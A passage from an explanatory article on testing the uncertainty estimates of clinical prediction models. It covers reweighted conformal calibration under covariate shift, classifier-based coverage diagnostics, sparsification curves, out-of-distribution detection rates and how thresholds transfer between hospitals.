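A second hospital may treat the same kinds of patient in different proportions. If half its patients are the rare kind, the intervals from the first example cover only 70% of outcomes there. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal calibration, which can correct for this. The rare patients' share rises from 10% to 50%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The common patients each get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

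The next table assumes normal errors and one constant width for everyone, except in the last row, where each group has its own.

| Calibration | Coverage, common | Coverage, rare | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first hospital | 95% | 45% | 90% | 70% |
| Reweighted for the second hospital | Almost 100% | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| Separate for each group | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

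Reweighting restores average coverage at the second hospital by making every interval about 2.1 times as wide, but coverage for the rare patients is still too low. Group-wise calibration works at both hospitals because it doesn't depend on the mix of patients. Reweighting is more useful when patients differ in many measurements at once and don't fall into a few groups.

Reweighting can't correct a hidden shift such as the lower dose in Groningen. It also requires every kind of patient at the new hospital to occur in the population that supplied the calibration data, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. The guarantee assumes the weights are known, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, but a developer usually has to estimate them from both hospitals' records.

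The weights also make coverage less stable, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration patients is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 900 common and 100 rare patients, this gives 1,000²/2,778, or 360. The guarantee is again an average over possible calibration samples. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that a hospital can aim for somewhat higher coverage to get a guarantee that holds with high probability for its own sample.

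### Searching for groups that nobody named

The list of groups may omit the one with the worst coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) searches for such failures by training a classifier to predict, from the patient's record, whether the interval contains the outcome. If coverage is 90% for every kind of patient, no classifier can do better than predicting 90% for everyone. If one does better on patients it was not trained on, coverage must vary between patients.

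Their recommended measure is the average of

s × (z − 0.9)

over the test patients. Here z is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and s is +1 if the classifier predicts coverage above 90% and −1 if it predicts coverage below. In the first example, a classifier that separates common from rare patients perfectly would give

0.9 × (0.95 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.45) = 0.09

so coverage is off by nine percentage points for the average patient, although it is exactly 90% overall. A weaker classifier would find a smaller deviation, so a low score can't prove that coverage is even.

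Braun and colleagues compared this measure with older ones on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise. They used 1,500 test cases and two sets of 90% intervals, one with a constant width and one that was perfect because it came from the true distribution.

| Measure | Constant width | Perfect intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation found by a classifier | 0.091 (true value 0.098) | −0.005 |
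| Average coverage gap between clusters of similar cases | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage in the worst slice of the data | 74% | 79% |

Clustering did not reveal the problem because the clusters hardly separated the noisy cases from the others. The worst-slice measure searches many slices for the one with the lowest coverage, so it finds apparent failures even when the intervals are perfect. Sorting cases by outcome also suggested a failure where there was none, because even a perfect interval misses the most extreme outcomes. The correlation between width and coverage was useless for the first set, where every interval had the same width.

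*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar classifier-based method and recommends at least 400 test cases, or more if the records have many fields. It also compares several kinds of interval on real data. In a health survey, constant-width intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes overall but only 44.2% in the worst slice. Intervals scaled by an estimate of local variability had the same overall coverage, but covered 80.4% in the worst slice and were a third narrower on average.

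Perfect intervals scored 79% in Braun and colleagues' simulation, so the 80.4% may reflect little more than chance, but the 44.2% is almost certainly a real failure. Romano and colleagues appear to have used the same survey, and they found that coverage differed by only five points between white and non-white participants. A comparison by race alone could therefore miss most of the problem. However, Romano and colleagues took the logarithm of the outcome, which reduces the largest errors, so the two results are not directly comparable.

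Variable widths don't always help this much. On a dataset of motor scores in Parkinson's disease, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found worst-slice coverage of 71.2% with constant widths and 74.3% with scaled ones.

All these measures can still miss a very small group. If 1% of patients have 45% coverage, they add only 0.0045 to the average deviation, and 400 test cases would include about four of them. The hospital has to look for such patients and report their coverage separately.

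### Error against width

The second part of the evaluation is to check whether the model gives wider intervals to patients with larger errors. A simple way is to sort patients by predicted standard deviation (σ), divide them into ten groups, and compare each group's root mean squared error with its average σ. If the errors rise with σ but are always twice as large, as with Model B, rescaling will fix the intervals. If the errors don't rise with σ, the width is not useful for ranking patients.

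A sparsification curve shows the same information in a form closer to clinical use. The tester withholds the predictions with the widest intervals, a few at a time, and recalculates the error of the rest. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 10 for 900 patients and 20 for another 100, and the model predicts both standard deviations correctly.

| Predictions withheld | Root mean squared error of the rest |
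|---|---|
| None | 11.4 |
| 10% at random | 11.4 |
| 10% with the widest intervals | 10.0 |
| 10% with the largest actual errors | 8.5 |

Papers often draw the last row as an ideal curve. No score can be expected to reach it, because some large errors are due to chance.

MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, drew such curves for four models that predict the results of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. These models predict risks, not continuous outcomes. Removing the more uncertain half of the 241 test patients raised the accuracy of the model for swallowing problems from 0.8 to over 0.9, whether ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout were used to estimate uncertainty.

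This result is useful but needs a comparison. Only 22% of patients in the full cohort had swallowing problems six months after treatment, so a rule that predicted none for everyone would be right for 78%. If the remaining half are mostly low-risk patients, that rule might do nearly as well on them as the model. A tester should report the accuracy of a constant prediction on those remaining patients, as with the potassium results.

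MacRae and colleagues also retrained the models on training sets of increasing size, which should reduce model uncertainty. The scores fell for only one of the four models, and only when they were based on disagreement within an ensemble. A score can therefore rank errors well without reflecting model uncertainty.

### Counting the unfamiliar patients it catches

To test detection, the hospital needs patients known to be unfamiliar, such as a group held out of training. Suppose it tests 1,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar patients, and sets each score's threshold to flag 5% of the familiar ones.

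| Score | Familiar patients flagged | Unfamiliar patients flagged | Unfamiliar patients missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 50 | 20 | 80 | 29% |
| Another score | 50 | 60 | 40 | 55% |

The last column depends on how common unfamiliar patients are. With 10 of them per 1,000 familiar patients, the shares fall to 4% for the width and 11% for the other score, although neither score has become worse. A test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar patients will therefore make the flags look far more trustworthy than they are on a ward.

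AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar patients are, but it can hide how many of them a usable threshold misses. If both scores are normally distributed, with the same spread among familiar and unfamiliar patients, the rows in the table correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.91. The score in the first row misses four in five unfamiliar patients, even though an AUROC of 0.71 may sound respectable.

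The tester should then check the prediction errors and interval coverage for the 80 patients whom the width missed. If their intervals contain 90% of outcomes, the missing warnings did little harm. If coverage is 50%, the threshold is unsafe. The tester should run the same check on the 60 patients flagged by the other score, because a hospital gains nothing by withholding accurate predictions, even when the flag correctly identifies an unfamiliar patient.

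Two further comparisons take little work. The first is with a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone outside the training age range, which may catch the same patients. The second is with a model whose training data includes the held-out group. If that model gives the group equally wide intervals, the original widths probably reflected noisy outcomes rather than unfamiliarity.

With few unfamiliar patients, the test can't estimate the detection rate precisely. Catching 20 of 100 of these patients gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29% for the detection rate, while catching 2 of 10 gives roughly 6% to 51%.

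### Choosing the test groups

The test should include both very different and slightly different patients, because a score that detects the first group may miss the second, as the intensive care results with newborns showed. For a model trained on adults, newborns are very different, and adults under 30 who take warfarin may be slightly different. Slightly different groups usually matter more in practice, because staff are less likely to notice them without help.

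The test also has to check for a hidden shift. No score computed from the records can reveal one, so the hospital needs measured outcomes to detect it.

A small number of outcomes is enough to detect a large failure. Suppose a hospital checks the 90% intervals of its first 20 patients and stops using the model if five or more intervals miss the outcome. If coverage is still 90%, this rule gives a false alarm 4% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 60%, the rule detects the failure 95% of the time. It detects a fall to 80% only 37% of the time, so smaller failures require more patients. The hospital should also check the average signed error, because intervals that are too wide can contain the outcomes even when the predictions are biased.

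A temporal test, which trains on earlier patients and tests on later ones, is often the easiest way to get a real shift, because treatment, equipment and record-keeping may have changed between the two groups. MacRae and colleagues had swallowing and dry-mouth data on patients from 2007 to 2024, a period that included several radiotherapy techniques. They split this cohort at random and found no significant differences between the development and test patients in the characteristics they compared. Their results are therefore informative only about familiar patients, and they acknowledge that they did not test on data from another institution. Training on the earlier years and testing on the later ones would have given some evidence about shift without new data.

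Testing at a second hospital is a stronger test because more can differ at once, including practices that nobody records. This can also make a failure there hard to explain. Tests on single held-out groups can help narrow down the cause.

### Moving a threshold to another hospital

MacRae and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold on validation patients, for example the one at which the remaining predictions reach 90% to 95% accuracy. But in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of models for Alzheimer's disease, Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026) advise researchers to reassess uncertainty on external data and not to assume that one threshold works across settings. The review has no measurements of its own on this point, but in the image benchmark, variance thresholds set the same way flagged almost a third of the heart images and hardly any of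 the tissue images.

A modest change in the widths can greatly change the share of patients flagged. In an invented example, σ has a mean of 12 mmHg and a standard deviation of 3 among the first hospital's patients, and a threshold of 16.9 flags 5% of them. At the second hospital, the same threshold flags 16% of patients if the mean is 14 and 1% if it is 10.

The second hospital could reset the threshold so that it again flags 5% of patients. That would control the workload, but it would also remove a warning, because the new threshold would flag 5% however unfamiliar the patients were. It is safer to keep the original threshold for monitoring the group as a whole and use local outcomes to choose a separate threshold for withholding predictions.

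The threshold should also apply to the original scores rather than rescaled ones. To compare methods, MacRae and colleagues rescaled some of their scores so that the lowest in the test group became 0 and the highest became 1. They warn that the result is not ready for clinical use. If σ runs from 5 to 25 in a group, a patient with σ = 15 gets a rescaled score of 0.5. Adding one patient with σ = 45 lowers that score to 0.25, even though the first patient and their prediction have not changed.
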